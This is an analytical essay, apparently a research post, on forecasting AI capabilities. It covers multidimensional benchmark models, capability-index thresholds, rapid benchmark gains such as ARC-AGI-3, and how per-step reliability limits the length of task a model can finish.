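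Lopsidedness matters because people designed most jobs around what they find easy. An employer may require a chemistry degree in a job advertisement but doesn't list remembering last week's meeting. For an AI system, the chemistry may be easier than remembering the meeting. To measure how uneven human work is for AI systems, researchers need to put people and AI systems on the same scales.

### Four axes with people on them

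Epoch AI's Capabilities Index combines each AI model's scores on many benchmarks into a single number. People don't fit well on this scale. Three volunteers scored close to 100% on VPCT, which consists of visual puzzles, but skilled people from other fields scored 22% on GPQA Diamond's four-option graduate science questions, slightly worse than guessing. Many AI models do worse than people on VPCT and better on GPQA Diamond, and a single index can't rank people both above and below the same models.

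An extension of the index, fitted in summer 2026, uses four skill axes instead of one and includes nine groups of people, from average adults to committees of experts. It uses the compensatory form, with four skill levels for each test-taker, four positive loadings and a difficulty for each benchmark, and a logistic curve that starts from the score expected from guessing.

Only 6% of the possible combinations of test-taker and benchmark have a score, or about six scores per test-taker, and many arrangements of skills and loadings explain those scores equally well. Without further assumptions, repeated runs produced two different sets of axes. The analysts therefore added two assumptions. The first is a strict ordering of some human groups, so that a domain expert is at least as good as a skilled generalist on every axis. The second is a mild expectation that each release in a family of AI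 models improves on the last. With both assumptions, all ten runs produced the same axes.

Using four axes instead of one greatly improved prediction. It raised the total log-probability of scores left out of the fitting by about 1,000, with a standard error of 33. The two added assumptions accounted for about 107 of that gain, with a standard error of 18.

| Axis | Typical benchmarks | Best AI models against people, late August 2026 |
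|---|---|---|
| Fluid intelligence | ARC-AGI, VPCT | Probably above average adults, below experts |
| Scientific knowledge and reasoning | GPQA, FrontierMath | Above every human group |
| Agentic capabilities | SWE-Bench Pro, Remote Labor Index | About level with skilled generalists |
| Legacy question-answering | OpenBookQA, BoolQ | Unclear, since the leading models have no scores |

The AI models share the kind of uneven skill profile that correlations can't detect, and the gaps in it amount to years. On the science axis, every AI model since 2023 scores above the human groups. On fluid intelligence, the leading models would reach the domain-expert level in the spring of 2027 if the recent trend continues in a straight line. If a task required expert level on both axes, AI models would therefore meet the fluid-intelligence requirement about four years after the science requirement.

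Both sides of that comparison are uncertain. The science benchmarks measure broad recall more than research ability. Specialists with doctorates scored only 43% on one of the chemistry tests, while the best AI model scored 81%. Four of the ten runs also placed the human groups differently. In those runs, the leading AI models are still below the average adult on fluid intelligence but close to overtaking every human group on agentic work.

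The analysts also tried the product formula, but the fit did not converge. A mixed formula, which adds interaction terms to the sum, converged only under heavy constraints and made worse predictions, so they kept the sum. Should a forecaster conclude from this that AI models can make up for weak skills with strong ones?

### What a total score conceals

The product formula is hard to fit even when it is correct. Wang and Nydick (2014), in *Comparing Two Algorithms for Calibrating the Restricted Non-Compensatory Multidimensional IRT Model*, call its item parameters "notoriously difficult to accurately estimate" and cite this as one reason few researchers use it. DeMars (2016), in *Partially-compensatory multi-dimensional IRT models*, generated artificial answers from a product formula and from one with an interaction term, then fitted both formulas and a plain sum to them. The plain sum sometimes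 fitted best, even though it had not produced the data. For some items, the product formula's estimated parameters were far from the true values.

Spray and colleagues measured how much data it takes to tell a sum from a product. They designed a 20-item test in which each item drew on two skills and followed the sum, then found the closest-matching product version of each item. The share of test-takers at each total score would differ by at most 1.5 percentage points between the two versions.

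With uncorrelated skills, reliably telling the two tests apart took 1,678 total scores from each. It took 7,466 at a correlation of 0.5 and 15,311 at 0.75. The formulas disagree mainly about test-takers who are low on one skill, especially when the other is high. Such people become rarer as the skills overlap more. *Dynamical Non-Compensatory Multidimensional IRT Model Using Variational Approximation* (Tamano and Mochihashi, 2023) also cites simulations in which the difference in errors between the two formulas vanished as the correlation rose.

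A total test score can hide whether one skill makes up for the lack of another. Suppose a school test has ten items on fractions, ten on equations and ten that combine the two. A pupil who knows fractions but not equations gets 10 out of 30 if the combined items need both skills, and perhaps 15 if knowing fractions partly compensates. A statistician who sees only the total could instead attribute the lower score to a weaker pupil or harder combined items. The answers to individual items leave much less room for those explanations, because they show that the pupil got every fraction item right and every combined item wrong.

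In simulations by Spray and colleagues, the difference did persist at the level of single items, but it was small. An ideal observer who knew everything about both formulas and saw the response to one item could tell which formula had produced it less than 60% of the time on every item, where guessing would be right 50% of the time. Detecting a conjunction of skills therefore takes many answers. The four-axis fit had only a few whole-benchmark scores per AI model, so its failure to converge on a product is about what one would expect whether or not real tasks need all their skills at once.

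Fitting a sum to answers that a product generated also distorts the skill profile, in ways that Tamano and colleagues worked out. Test-takers who are high on one skill and low on the other get estimates that are too low, mostly on their stronger skill, because the sum wrongly predicts that they will succeed on combined items. Test-takers near the average on both skills get estimates that are slightly too high.

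For AI models, this would mean that a compensatory index understates an uneven system's strengths, and therefore its surplus. The bias should be small where some benchmarks draw almost entirely on one axis, because those benchmarks measure the strong skill without interference from the weak one.

Large sets of answers to single items do exist. Liu, Xu and Gu (2026), in *Scalable Text-Embedding-informed Cognitive Diagnosis of Large Language Models*, analysed about 2.5 million answers from 2,765 language models to 903 hard competition maths problems. They sorted the problems into 28 groups by the skills involved and treated each skill as something a model either has or lacks. A model's chance of solving a problem then takes one of two values, depending on whether it has all the skills the problem needs. This is the missing-piece picture in its original form. Liu and colleagues assumed it because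 multi-step maths problems commonly need several skills jointly, so their fit doesn't test it.

### A test on planning problems

*What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared a sum with a product on single items. It used ACPBench-Hard, a benchmark of formal planning puzzles such as moving parcels by truck and plane. The benchmark has eight kinds of question, with 130 items each. Nine open-weight AI models answered all 1,040 items under three conditions: giving the answer directly, reasoning in writing first, and working as an agent that kept track of its search in files. Each pairing of model and condition counted as a separate test-taker, for a total of 27.

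They fitted formulas with one to four skill dimensions, hiding a fifth of the answers at a time and predicting them from the rest. The table gives the average prediction error, measured as the negative logarithm of the probability the formula assigned to what actually happened.

| Dimensions | Sum | Product |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.357 | 0.357 |
| 2 | 0.353 | 0.325 |
| 3 | 0.352 | 0.321 |
| 4 | 0.352 | 0.319 |

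With one dimension, the two formulas are the same. An error of 0.357 corresponds to giving the actual outcome a probability of about 70%, and 0.325 to about 72%. Nearly all of this modest gain comes from adding the product's second dimension. Huang and colleagues preferred two dimensions to four because of two standard criteria that penalise extra parameters. On the Akaike criterion, where lower is better, the two-dimensional product scored 20,978, the one-dimensional formula 21,245 and the two-dimensional sum 23,033. On the Bayesian criterion, the product's lead over one dimension was much narrower, 21,408 to 21,460.

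The Bayesian result is fragile because it depends on the choice of sample size. Its penalty for each parameter is the logarithm of the sample size, and the published values imply a sample size of nine, the number of AI models. The one-dimensional formula would have scored better with any sample size of ten or more, and the study had 27 test-takers and 28,080 answers. The prediction errors are better evidence because they don't depend on that choice.

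A more serious problem with comparing the sum and the product is that every loading in the study's sum equals 1. An item therefore depends only on the total of a test-taker's skills, which a single number can represent. This makes the two-, three- and four-dimensional sums equivalent to the one-dimensional formula with redundant parameters, which explains why their errors barely change. In the product, an item can be hard on one dimension and easy on the other. The natural model to compare with the product is a sum whose loadings vary by item, as they vary by benchmark in the four-axis fit, but the study doesn't report one.

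The results support the claim that planning takes more than one ability. They are much weaker evidence that the abilities multiply, especially since a sum with free loadings can closely approximate a product.

The two dimensions are easy to interpret. Questions about which actions are possible now, and what happens after taking one, are hard mainly on the first. Questions about which facts could ever become true, which actions could ever become possible, and which facts every successful plan must pass through are hard mainly on the second. The researchers call the first "operational reasoning" and the second "structural enumeration". Only the first improved with scale. A regression across the test-takers gave these coefficients:

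| Change | First dimension | Second dimension |
|---|---|---|
| One unit of log model size | +4.34 | +0.07 |
| Written reasoning, against answering directly | +1.81 | −0.39 |
| Working in files, against answering directly | +1.97 | −1.19 |

If this pattern is real, the missing-piece argument depends on it, and a strong shared factor would seem to rule it out. As developers scale up their models, one ability improves and builds up a surplus while the other stays flat. But part of the flatness may come from the hardest items, which nearly every model fails. Across the benchmark, the models succeeded only 3% of the time when asked to name an action that could never become possible, and scores that close to zero can't reveal small gains. The largest model had 27 billion parameters, so the study provides no direct evidence about the leading systems of 2026, which may have the second ability. Huang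 and colleagues acknowledge both limits.

The researchers also tried supplying the missing part. For each problem, they used a conventional planning program to work out which facts or actions were reachable, then put the full list into Qwen3.5-27B's prompt. Accuracy on questions about reachable facts rose from 57% to 70%. The gain came from the list's content, since a false list that supported the wrong answer lowered accuracy and irrelevant text of the same length made no difference. A partial list also lowered accuracy, to 37%. In the fitted formula, the full list raised the model's level on the second dimension and had no clear effect on the first.

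Accuracy barely changed on the other two kinds of question that are hard on the second dimension. It went from 54% to 52% on facts that every plan must pass through, and from 7% to 10% on impossible actions. The first result is easy to explain, since a list of reachable facts doesn't show which of them are unavoidable. The second is more surprising, because the model had a list of the actions that could ever become possible and still usually failed to name one outside it. Some further requirement must have been limiting its accuracy.

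## Thresholds on a shared factor

A single ability that rises steadily can still bring rapid changes in what a system can do, if success on a task depends on passing some level of that ability. The single-number version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) rests on an equation that shows how rapid those changes should be:

$$\text{score} = \sigma\big(\alpha(C - D)\big).$$

Here $C$ is the model's capability (its ECI value), and $D$ is the benchmark's difficulty on the same scale. The logistic curve $\sigma$ turns the difference into an expected score, so a model scores 50% when its capability equals the difficulty. The slope $\alpha$ is how much one index point adds to the log-odds of success.

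Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two benchmarks that both have a difficulty of 145.4. WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, has a slope of 0.08, and ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, has a slope of 0.21. A model that improves from 140 to 150 should go from 39% to 59% on WeirdML, but from 25% to 72% on ARC-AGI.

The zero and the unit of the index are arbitrary. The predicted scores stay the same if you add the same number to every capability and difficulty, or if you double them all and halve every slope. Epoch AI therefore fixes the scale by convention, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. GPT-5's score is 15% higher, but this doesn't mean it is 15% more capable. A difference of 20 points means a gap as large as the one between those two models, which came out fourteen months apart.

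### How long a crossing takes

A score of 10% corresponds to log-odds of −2.20 and a score of 90% to +2.20, so the climb between them covers 4.39 units of log-odds, or $4.39/\alpha$ index points. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* puts the recent growth of the best score at about 15 points a year. At that speed:

| Slope | Points from 10% to 90% | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 0.08 (WeirdML) | 55 | 44 months |
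| 0.2 (close to ARC-AGI) | 22 | 18 months |
| 0.5 | 8.8 | 7 months |

A slope of 0.5 is much steeper than either published example. The slope would have to be about 3.5, seventeen times that of ARC-AGI, for the whole climb to fit into a month.

### Many tasks at once

One task crossing its threshold matters little by itself. The missing-piece argument predicts that many tasks become feasible together. To see when a shared factor could bring that about, let $g(D)$ be the number of tasks per index point with thresholds at difficulty $D$, and suppose that each task switches from failure to success exactly at its threshold. If $N$ is the number of feasible tasks, then

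$$\frac{dN}{dt} = g(C)\,\frac{dC}{dt}.$$

The rate of new successes is the density of thresholds at the system's current level, $g(C)$, times the speed at which that level rises. With soft thresholds, a weighted average of the density replaces $g(C)$, with 80% of the weight in a window $4.39/\alpha$ points wide. This spreads any burst of successes over a longer time.

Suppose ten tasks become possible with each index point. At 15 points a year, a system gains 150 tasks a year. Now suppose another 300 tasks have thresholds within a single two-point range. The system crosses that range in about seven weeks and gains 320 tasks, a little over two years' worth at the old rate. A ten-year discontinuity would need a cluster of about 1,500 tasks. So a steadily rising factor can produce a real jump, but only if a great many tasks become possible at nearly the same level.

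Such a cluster could arise if many tasks had the same hardest requirement. If thousands of office jobs all depended on remembering last week's meeting, and everything else in them were easier for the system, their thresholds would coincide.

A benchmark's slope gives some evidence of how closely its thresholds cluster. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, the paper behind the index, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) interpret the slope as a measure of how widely difficulty varies among a benchmark's tasks. If every question had an exact threshold, the score at a given level would be the share of questions with thresholds below it. A logistic curve with slope $\alpha$ would then mean that the thresholds have a standard deviation of $\pi/(\sqrt{3}\,\alpha)$. That is 8.6 points for ARC-AGI, or about seven months of progress, and 23 points for WeirdML, or about eighteen months. Both figures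 are upper limits, because whether a model answers a given question correctly also depends partly on chance.

But benchmarks are an unusual sample of tasks. The short essay *A benchmark is a sensor* explains that a thousand questions of equal difficulty can detect small differences between models close to that level, while questions of mixed difficulty cover a wider range less precisely. People who build benchmarks to rank the leading models therefore have a reason to choose questions near the current frontier. Nobody selects real work this way, so its thresholds are probably more spread out.

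Difficulty varies far more between benchmarks than within one, even in a single subject. Epoch AI's *Interpreting ECI* lists models' index values beside their scores on GSM8K (school word problems), OTIS Mock AIME (competition problems) and the first three tiers of FrontierMath (harder problems, up to research level). A selection:

| Model | ECI | GSM8K | Mock AIME | FrontierMath 1–3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
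| LLaMA-65B | 111.7 | 54% | – | – |
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 125.7 | 92% | 1% | – |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) | 130.0 | – | 7% | 1% |
| Grok 3 | 138.1 | – | 56% | 4% |
| GPT-5 (medium) | 150.0 | – | 87% | 25% |

GPT-4 had nearly mastered school problems but could solve almost no competition problems. The halfway points of the two tests are about 27 points apart, or almost two years of progress at the recent rate. On this evidence, mathematical ability arrives in fairly quick stages with long gaps between them.

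### Many requirements and one factor

A task with many requirements might seem to have a sharper threshold, since success needs everything to go right at once. Take a task with $K$ equally hard requirements that all depend on the same factor. Let $\theta$ be the log-odds of meeting any one of them, and suppose that chance failures on different requirements are independent. The system then succeeds with probability

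$$P = \sigma(\theta)^K, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \theta = -\ln\!\big(P^{-1/K} - 1\big).$$

Setting $P$ to 10%, 50% and 90% gives the midpoint and the width of the climb. The last two columns assume a slope of 0.2 and a gain of 15 index points a year, so the log-odds rise by one unit every four months.

| Requirements | Midpoint | Width, 10% to 90% | Delay of midpoint | Length of climb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
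| 1 | 0 | 4.39 | – | 17.6 months |
| 2 | 0.88 | 3.69 | 3.5 months | 14.8 months |
| 10 | 2.63 | 3.20 | 10.5 months | 12.8 months |
| 100 | 4.97 | 3.10 | 19.9 months | 12.4 months |

With $K$ requirements, the midpoint rises by roughly $\ln K$, without limit, but the width never falls below 3.08. A task with a hundred requirements reaches its midpoint twenty months later than a task with one, and the climb still takes a year.

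This is because success with a large $K$ depends on high reliability on every requirement. When reliability is high, the chance of failing a given requirement is close to $e^{-\theta}$, and the overall success rate is close to $\exp(-Ke^{-\theta})$. Multiplying the number of requirements by ten therefore has the same effect as lowering $\theta$ by $\ln 10$, or 2.30. The curve shifts but keeps its shape, and a system that gains 2.30 units returns to its earlier success rate. Having to meet every requirement thus mainly delays success and makes its rise only a little sharper.

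The exception is the start of the climb, where going from 0.1% to 10% takes 4.71 units with one requirement but only 1.35 with ten. A score that has been stuck near zero will therefore rise much faster at first if the task has ten requirements, even though the rest of the climb is nearly as long as with one.

Both assumptions in the formula tend to exaggerate the effect. If one requirement is much harder than the others, it mostly determines the result, and the width moves back towards 4.39. If the same mistake tends to cause failure on several requirements at once, the task is effectively one with fewer requirements.

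### ARC-AGI-3 and FrontierMath

Scores on two benchmarks rose so quickly in 2026 that they look like counterexamples. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of interactive, game-like environments, all of which people can solve. According to the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the best of the leading models scored 0.50% when the benchmark was released in March. The foundation's *Claude Opus 5* reports a score of 30.16% in July, and its *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports 62.7% at the start of September.

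In log-odds, the score rose from −5.29 to −0.84 and then to 0.52, a total gain of 5.8 units in less than six months. However, Epoch AI's *GPT-6 Astra* (2026) puts that model at 167 on the index, 17 points above GPT-5 thirteen months earlier, so the frontier was rising at about its usual speed. At 15 points a year, it would have risen by about seven points between March and September, enough to lift a score of 0.5% only to about 2% on a benchmark with ARC-AGI's slope.

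The equation can accommodate this, but only with a slope of about 0.8, four times that of ARC-AGI. Conjunction could account for part of the difference. If each environment has ten equally hard requirements, going from 0.5% to 62.7% takes only 2.7 units on each requirement, and the slope falls to about 0.4. That is still nearly twice as steep as ARC-AGI's. (These estimates use the general trend of the frontier, not the index values of the particular models, which come from different companies.)

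Changing the harness, the software that passes observations to a model and carries out its moves, had an even larger effect. The 62.7% comes from ARC Prize's Standard harness, which the foundation treats as the like-for-like figure. On the same day, the same model scored 99.9% with a harness that used context-management features designed by OpenAI. The failure rate fell from 37.3% to 0.1% with no change in the model, so a rise in a shared factor can't explain it. Help with managing context seems to have removed a bottleneck, which makes this the closest of these results to a missing piece. However, the difference between 0.50% and 99.9% does not measure six months of progress, because it includes the effect of changing the harness.

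FrontierMath Tier 4, the benchmark's hardest problems, fits the smooth curve better. The QbitAI article *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) gives a best score of about 5% at the launch in July 2025 and 97.6% for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. The launch score was two or three of the original 50 problems, and the later score was 42 of the 43 problems in a corrected version. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* reports that the revision addressed errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. A model can't score on a problem with a wrong official answer, so the old set may have had a ceiling well below 100%, and part of the rise comes from the corrections.

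*A benchmark is a sensor* fits the ECI equation to Tier 4 and finds that a score of 50% corresponds to an index value of about 162 and a score of 95% to 176, plus or minus 4. The slope is therefore about 0.2, and by symmetry a score of 5% corresponds to about 147. That is close to the 146 that Epoch AI lists for Grok 4, released in the month of the launch. At Astra's index value of 167, the curve gives a score of about 75%. Astra's actual score would correspond to an index value near 180, which puts it perhaps ten months ahead of the curve. According to the essay, its curves are rough, especially near the top, and the corrected problems could account for some of that lead.

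Even if all of the excess is real, it is small compared with ten years of progress at once. If ARC-AGI-3 had ARC-AGI's slope, the gain on it would have taken about 22 months instead of less than six.

### Targeted training

Developers may also have trained for these benchmarks specifically. ARC-AGI-3 was new in March, so the models tested then had little chance to practise on anything like it. Later models could have learned from similar games without seeing the hidden ones. Training on logic raised logic scores far more than training on other subjects did, and practice on interactive games could likewise raise scores on such games steeply while the shared factor rose no faster than usual.

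Ho and colleagues looked for this kind of effect across benchmarks. They counted a benchmark as "optimized-for" if at least one leading developer had publicly reported a score on it. Using only benchmarks from 2024 onwards, they estimated each model's capability once from the optimized-for benchmarks and once from the rest. The first estimate was 0.12 units higher on the paper's original scale, about a fifth of an average year's progress. Random divisions of the benchmarks often produced differences nearly as large, with an average p-value of 0.22. This is reassuring about the index as a whole, but an average over nine or ten benchmarks could easily miss a large effect on one. Reporting a score is also only weak evidence that a developer trained for the benchmark.

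Models with nearly the same index value can score very differently on a benchmark. Falcon-40B, from March 2023, has an index value of 104.4 in Epoch AI's table and scored 25% on GSM8K. Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B, from September 2024, has an index value of 104.2 and scored 66%. If the shared factor alone determined success at school maths, the two should have scored about the same. The later model probably had training data better suited to maths, although it is also a specialised coding model, and the index may understate its capability.

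The same comparison could distinguish between the two explanations for ARC-AGI-3, using a small model released late in 2026 with the same index value as the best models of March. If the benchmark has a steep threshold on the shared factor, the small model should also score near 0.5%. If developers have been training on similar games, it should score much higher.

### Predicting a threshold from weaker models

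Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, tried to forecast such thresholds before strong models reached them. Scaling laws usually relate performance to the computing power used in training, so fitting one usually requires training many models of different sizes. Ruan and colleagues used published models instead.

Across 77 models from 21 families, three principal components explained about 97% of the variance in scores on standard benchmarks of knowledge, common sense, maths, code and other skills. The first component alone explained nearly 80%. Within each family, a model's level on the first component rose linearly with the logarithm of its training compute, with an $R^2$ above 0.9. Families differed mainly in how efficiently they turned compute into capability. A forecaster can therefore use the first component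 to compare models from different families on one scale, which compute alone would not allow.

To predict performance on a new task, Ruan and colleagues fitted a logistic curve to a weighted sum of the three components. They normally fitted it on the 47 models trained with no more compute than Llama-2-7B, then tested it on the 30 trained with more. Earlier researchers had called four of the tasks "emergent", meaning that success seemed to appear abruptly at a certain scale. These were three-digit subtraction, two-digit multiplication, unscrambling words and answering questions in Persian. The curve was smooth on all four, and results from models only slightly better than chance were often enough to show where performance would rise. Predictions based on training compute were much worse.

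The apparent jumps came partly from sparse data. With only five models spread over several orders of magnitude of compute, a steep but continuous curve looks like a step. The researchers published their fitted curves in May 2024, and in September they found that the curves again predicted 20 newer models well, including Llama 3.1-405B. This is stronger evidence than the original fit, because nobody could have adjusted the curves to suit the new models.

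Their results for AI agents are less well supported. They used models weaker than GPT-3.5 to accurately predict GPT-4's score on two collections of agent tasks, and programming ability contributed heavily to the predictions. But holding out the top tenth of the models left only one or two for testing the predictions on each collection.

The method also needs at least a few models to have started improving on the benchmark. Ruan and colleagues had the opposite problem with arithmetic, where so many models were near a perfect score that they had to lower the cutoff to make the test difficult. In March 2026, ARC-AGI-3 provided almost no useful data for fitting, since a score of 0.5% lies on the flat part of the curve. Ho and colleagues suspect that the index overestimates the difficulty of new benchmarks for this reason. A forecaster who relied on the index would then expect a new benchmark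 to stay difficult for longer than it does, and the eventual rise in scores would surprise them even if the underlying factor had stayed on trend.

### A scale with no natural unit

All of these calculations treat an index point as the same amount of capability anywhere on the scale. Epoch AI says that, at least in theory, a gain of 10 points should be equally "impressive" from 100 to 110 and from 140 to 150. Gregory Lewis (2026), in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, argues that the data can't support this claim. Benchmark scores give good evidence about which model is better, but the distances between models come from the logistic curve that the analyst assumes.

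On the logistic curve, going from 95% to 99% is a larger gain than going from 50% to 80%, but on a straight line it is less than a seventh as large. Ho and colleagues found that a straight line, cut off at 0% and 100%, fitted the scores about as well as the logistic curve, explaining 86.8% of the variance compared with 86.4%.

Lewis concedes that changing the curve would not change the broad picture, since index values correlate at about 0.97 with the models' simple rank order. He is more worried that benchmarks change along with the models. If progress slowed while each new set of benchmarks packed its questions into a narrower range of difficulty, scores would still rise quickly. Only the index's assumption that every benchmark has the same curve, apart from a shift and a stretch, distinguishes this case from steady progress. Without that assumption, the data determine only the models'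 rank order.

Lewis applies this to the apparent speed-up of 2024. Ho and colleagues found that the frontier's rate of improvement nearly doubled from April of that year, from 0.35 to 0.69 of their units a year. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds the same pattern in several measures, around the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. But many new benchmarks also appeared at that time, mostly in maths, coding and multi-step reasoning. Lewis finds that benchmarks released from 2024 onwards have slopes about 1.5 times as steep as earlier ones. If the index has tilted towards the skills at which reasoning models excel, some of the acceleration comes from how it was measured.

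He rightly calls this far from conclusive. Benchmarks near the level of recent models have the most data, which could by itself produce steeper fitted slopes. The method that Ho and colleagues used to detect accelerations also reported an acceleration in 38% of the artificial data sets that contained none. A real acceleration in 2024 is plausible, but these tests don't establish it.

The choice of scale affects the size of a leap even more. Epoch AI noted when the index launched that a gain of 5 points roughly matched a doubling of METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time. Linear growth on the index therefore corresponds to exponential growth in the time horizon. Lewis points out that Claude Opus 4.5 has a time horizon of 293 minutes and Opus 4.6 one of 719. That gain of 426 minutes is larger than all the progress from zero to Opus 4.5, but it is only 1.3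 doublings in a long series.

Some claims don't depend on the scale. If we replace every capability $C$ and difficulty $D$ with $\varphi(C)$ and $\varphi(D)$, where $\varphi$ is any function that preserves order, a system that reached $D$ on a certain day still reaches $\varphi(D)$ on that day. So the order in which tasks become feasible and the calendar time between them stay the same. On any such scale, models mastered school problems before competition problems, and ARC-AGI-3 scores went from 0.5% to 62.7% in under six months.

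Rescaling the factor also leaves the number of tasks that become feasible each month unchanged, but it changes how that number divides into the density of thresholds and the speed of the factor. A burst of new successes could come from a factor rising steadily through a cluster of thresholds or from one surging through evenly spaced thresholds, and stretching the scale turns either description into the other. Researchers therefore cannot infer an acceleration, or the size of a leap, from the index without first justifying its unit.

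The same goes for discontinuities measured in years of earlier progress, because the analyst has to extend the old trend, and a trend that is straight on one scale bends on another. The *Great Eastern*'s lead also depended on the choice of trend line. Forecasts of crossing times have the same weakness. For example, the 18-month forecast for a slope of 0.2 depends on the frontier continuing to move at a constant speed on a logistic scale.

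Of these results, the one about conjunction depends most on the logistic curve. If success on a single requirement instead rises in a straight line to 100%, ten requirements cut the width of the climb by three quarters, and adding more can make it arbitrarily narrow. This is because the last few percent are harder to gain on the logistic curve than on the straight line. On any scale, success on a task with ten equally hard, independent requirements goes from 10% to 90% while success on each requirement goes from 79% to 99%. Whether success on the task rises abruptly depends on how long systems take to go from 79% to 99% on each requirement, compared with how long they took to go from 10% to 90% on one.

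## Reliability over many steps

A week of programming involves thousands of small steps, and one bad step can spoil the result. For tasks like this, measuring how long a task a system can finish is more useful than measuring how well it does on a task of fixed length. The length of task it can finish depends on its per-step reliability, the probability of getting a single step right.

Suppose a system gets each step right with probability $p$, independently of the other steps, and never recovers from an error. It completes a task of $n$ steps with probability $p^n$. Setting this equal to a required success rate $s$ and solving for the number of steps gives

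$$H = \frac{\ln s}{\ln p}.$$

| Per-step reliability | Log-odds | Length at 50% success | Length at 80% success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 2.20 | 7 steps | 2 steps |
| 99% | 4.60 | 69 steps | 22 steps |
| 99.5% | 5.29 | 138 steps | 45 steps |
| 99.9% | 6.91 | 693 steps | 223 steps |

Raising per-step accuracy from 99% to 99.5% would barely change the score on a test of single steps, yet it doubles the length of task the system can finish. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) uses the formula relating per-step accuracy to task length to argue that scores on short tasks can make progress appear to have slowed when it hasn't.

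If $p$ is the probability of getting a step right and $x$ is its log-odds, then $-\ln p$ is close to $e^{-x}$ for a reliable system, and the 50% length is about $0.69\,e^{x}$. Doubling that length requires raising the log-odds by $\ln 2$, or about 0.69. If the log-odds rise linearly, the 50% length therefore grows exponentially.

Epoch AI's rough rule is that METR's time horizon doubles with every five index points, which would mean each point adds 0.14 to the per-step log-odds. That slope is between those of WeirdML and ARC-AGI, so the same steady rise in ability could produce both the slow S-curves on ordinary benchmarks and the explosive-looking growth in task length.

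Task length can rise above this exponential trend only if per-step reliability jumps, and fixing one weak kind of step can cause such a jump. This is the missing-piece argument applied to kinds of step instead of skills. Suppose every tenth step is a piece of arithmetic that the system gets right 90% of the time, while it gets the other nine right 99.9% of the time. It would then complete tasks of 61 steps half the time. Making the other nine steps perfect would raise this length only to 66 steps, but raising arithmetic to 99.9% would raise it to 693. A developer could make that improvement in a day by adding a calculator.

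### Keeping a running total

Sinha and colleagues tested whether per-step reliability stays constant. They gave language models a dictionary that paired common five-letter words with integers from −99 to 99. In each turn they named a word, and the model had to look up its number, add it to a running total and report the new total. The prompt supplied all the knowledge and the whole plan, so the model only had to carry out the plan.

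Researchers tested seven open-weight models with 4 to 32 billion parameters, telling them to answer without writing out any reasoning. All but the two smallest were nearly perfect on the first turn. But by turn 15, even the best model, Qwen3-32B, had made at least one error in more than half of its runs. At a constant 99% reliability per turn, the share of error-free runs would have taken 69 turns to fall to half. Falling to half in 15 turns implies an average reliability of about 95.5% per turn, so reliability must have dropped after the near-perfect first turn.

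The researchers confirmed this by scoring each addition separately, so that a model got credit for adding the right number even when its previous total was wrong. Accuracy on these additions still declined as the conversation went on. Either the length of the conversation or the models' earlier mistakes caused the decline.

To separate the effect of conversation length from that of earlier errors, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with answers containing a chosen share of errors and measured its accuracy at turn 100. Even with no errors in the history, accuracy was lower than at the start, so length alone reduced it. Accuracy fell further as the share of errors rose. Models with more than 200 billion parameters were nearly perfect at turn 100 after an error-free history, but they too did worse after a history with errors. This is probably because language models learn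 to continue a text in the way it has been going, and a text full of mistakes tends to continue with more of them.

This effect disappeared when Qwen3 models reasoned in writing before each answer. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed the same even if every earlier answer was wrong. This may be because reinforcement learning rewards correct answers over plausible continuations. It may also be because the software deletes the reasoning from earlier turns, so the model reasons through each turn afresh. Deleting the earlier history also helped models that didn't reason in writing, which fits the second explanation.

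In a final experiment, the researchers put all the words into one turn and searched for the longest list that each model could add up correctly at least 80% of the time. Without written reasoning, even DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, two very large models, could handle no more than six words. With written reasoning, GPT-5 managed 2,176 steps, Claude 4 Sonnet 432, Grok 4 384 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. By the simple formula, GPT-5 made about one error in 9,800 steps and Claude 4 Sonnet one in 1,900. Both would score above 99.9% on a test of single steps, although GPT-5 could handle a list five times as long.

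These results describe models from 2025, and performance without written reasoning has since improved a great deal. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* (2026) finds that Astra, without written reasoning, probably succeeds half the time on tasks that take people 15 to 40 minutes. Using data up to April 2026, the same researchers had expected models to reach 30 minutes only by the end of the decade. Astra is roughly three years ahead of that forecast, a large lead but well short of ten years. The estimate is rough because Astra scores close to the top of their test.

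### Recovering from errors

The running total is also an unusually unforgiving task, because Sinha and colleagues count a run as failed after one wrong total, even if the model later corrects it. A programmer who mistypes a command sees an error message and tries again. If an agent repairs a fraction $c$ of its slips, only the rest are fatal, and the 50% length becomes roughly

$$H_{50} \approx \frac{0.69}{(1-p)(1-c)}.$$

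An agent that gets 99% of steps right and repairs 90% of its mistakes can finish about as long a task as one that gets 99.9% right and repairs none. The rate of unrepaired mistakes is the rate of mistakes times the share that the agent fails to repair, so skill at recovering can make up for frequent mistakes, as in a compensatory model. But some mistakes leave no visible trace. If one in twenty goes unnoticed, an agent that repairs all the others can finish tasks at most twenty times as long as it could without repairs.

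Agents often recover from errors in practice. Dang, Just and Jia (2026), in *Selecting Long-Horizon Trajectories for Reliable and Efficient Terminal-Agent Training*, trained an 8-billion-parameter model to work at a computer's command line by imitating a stronger model. One version, trained on about the first 12,000 tokens (words or parts of words) of each recorded session, succeeded in 111 attempts. In 82 of those, it ran into the task's main failure, diagnosed it and recovered. A version trained on the first 4,000 tokens did so in 61 of its 78 successes. A formula that treats every error as fatal would have counted most of these successes as failures.

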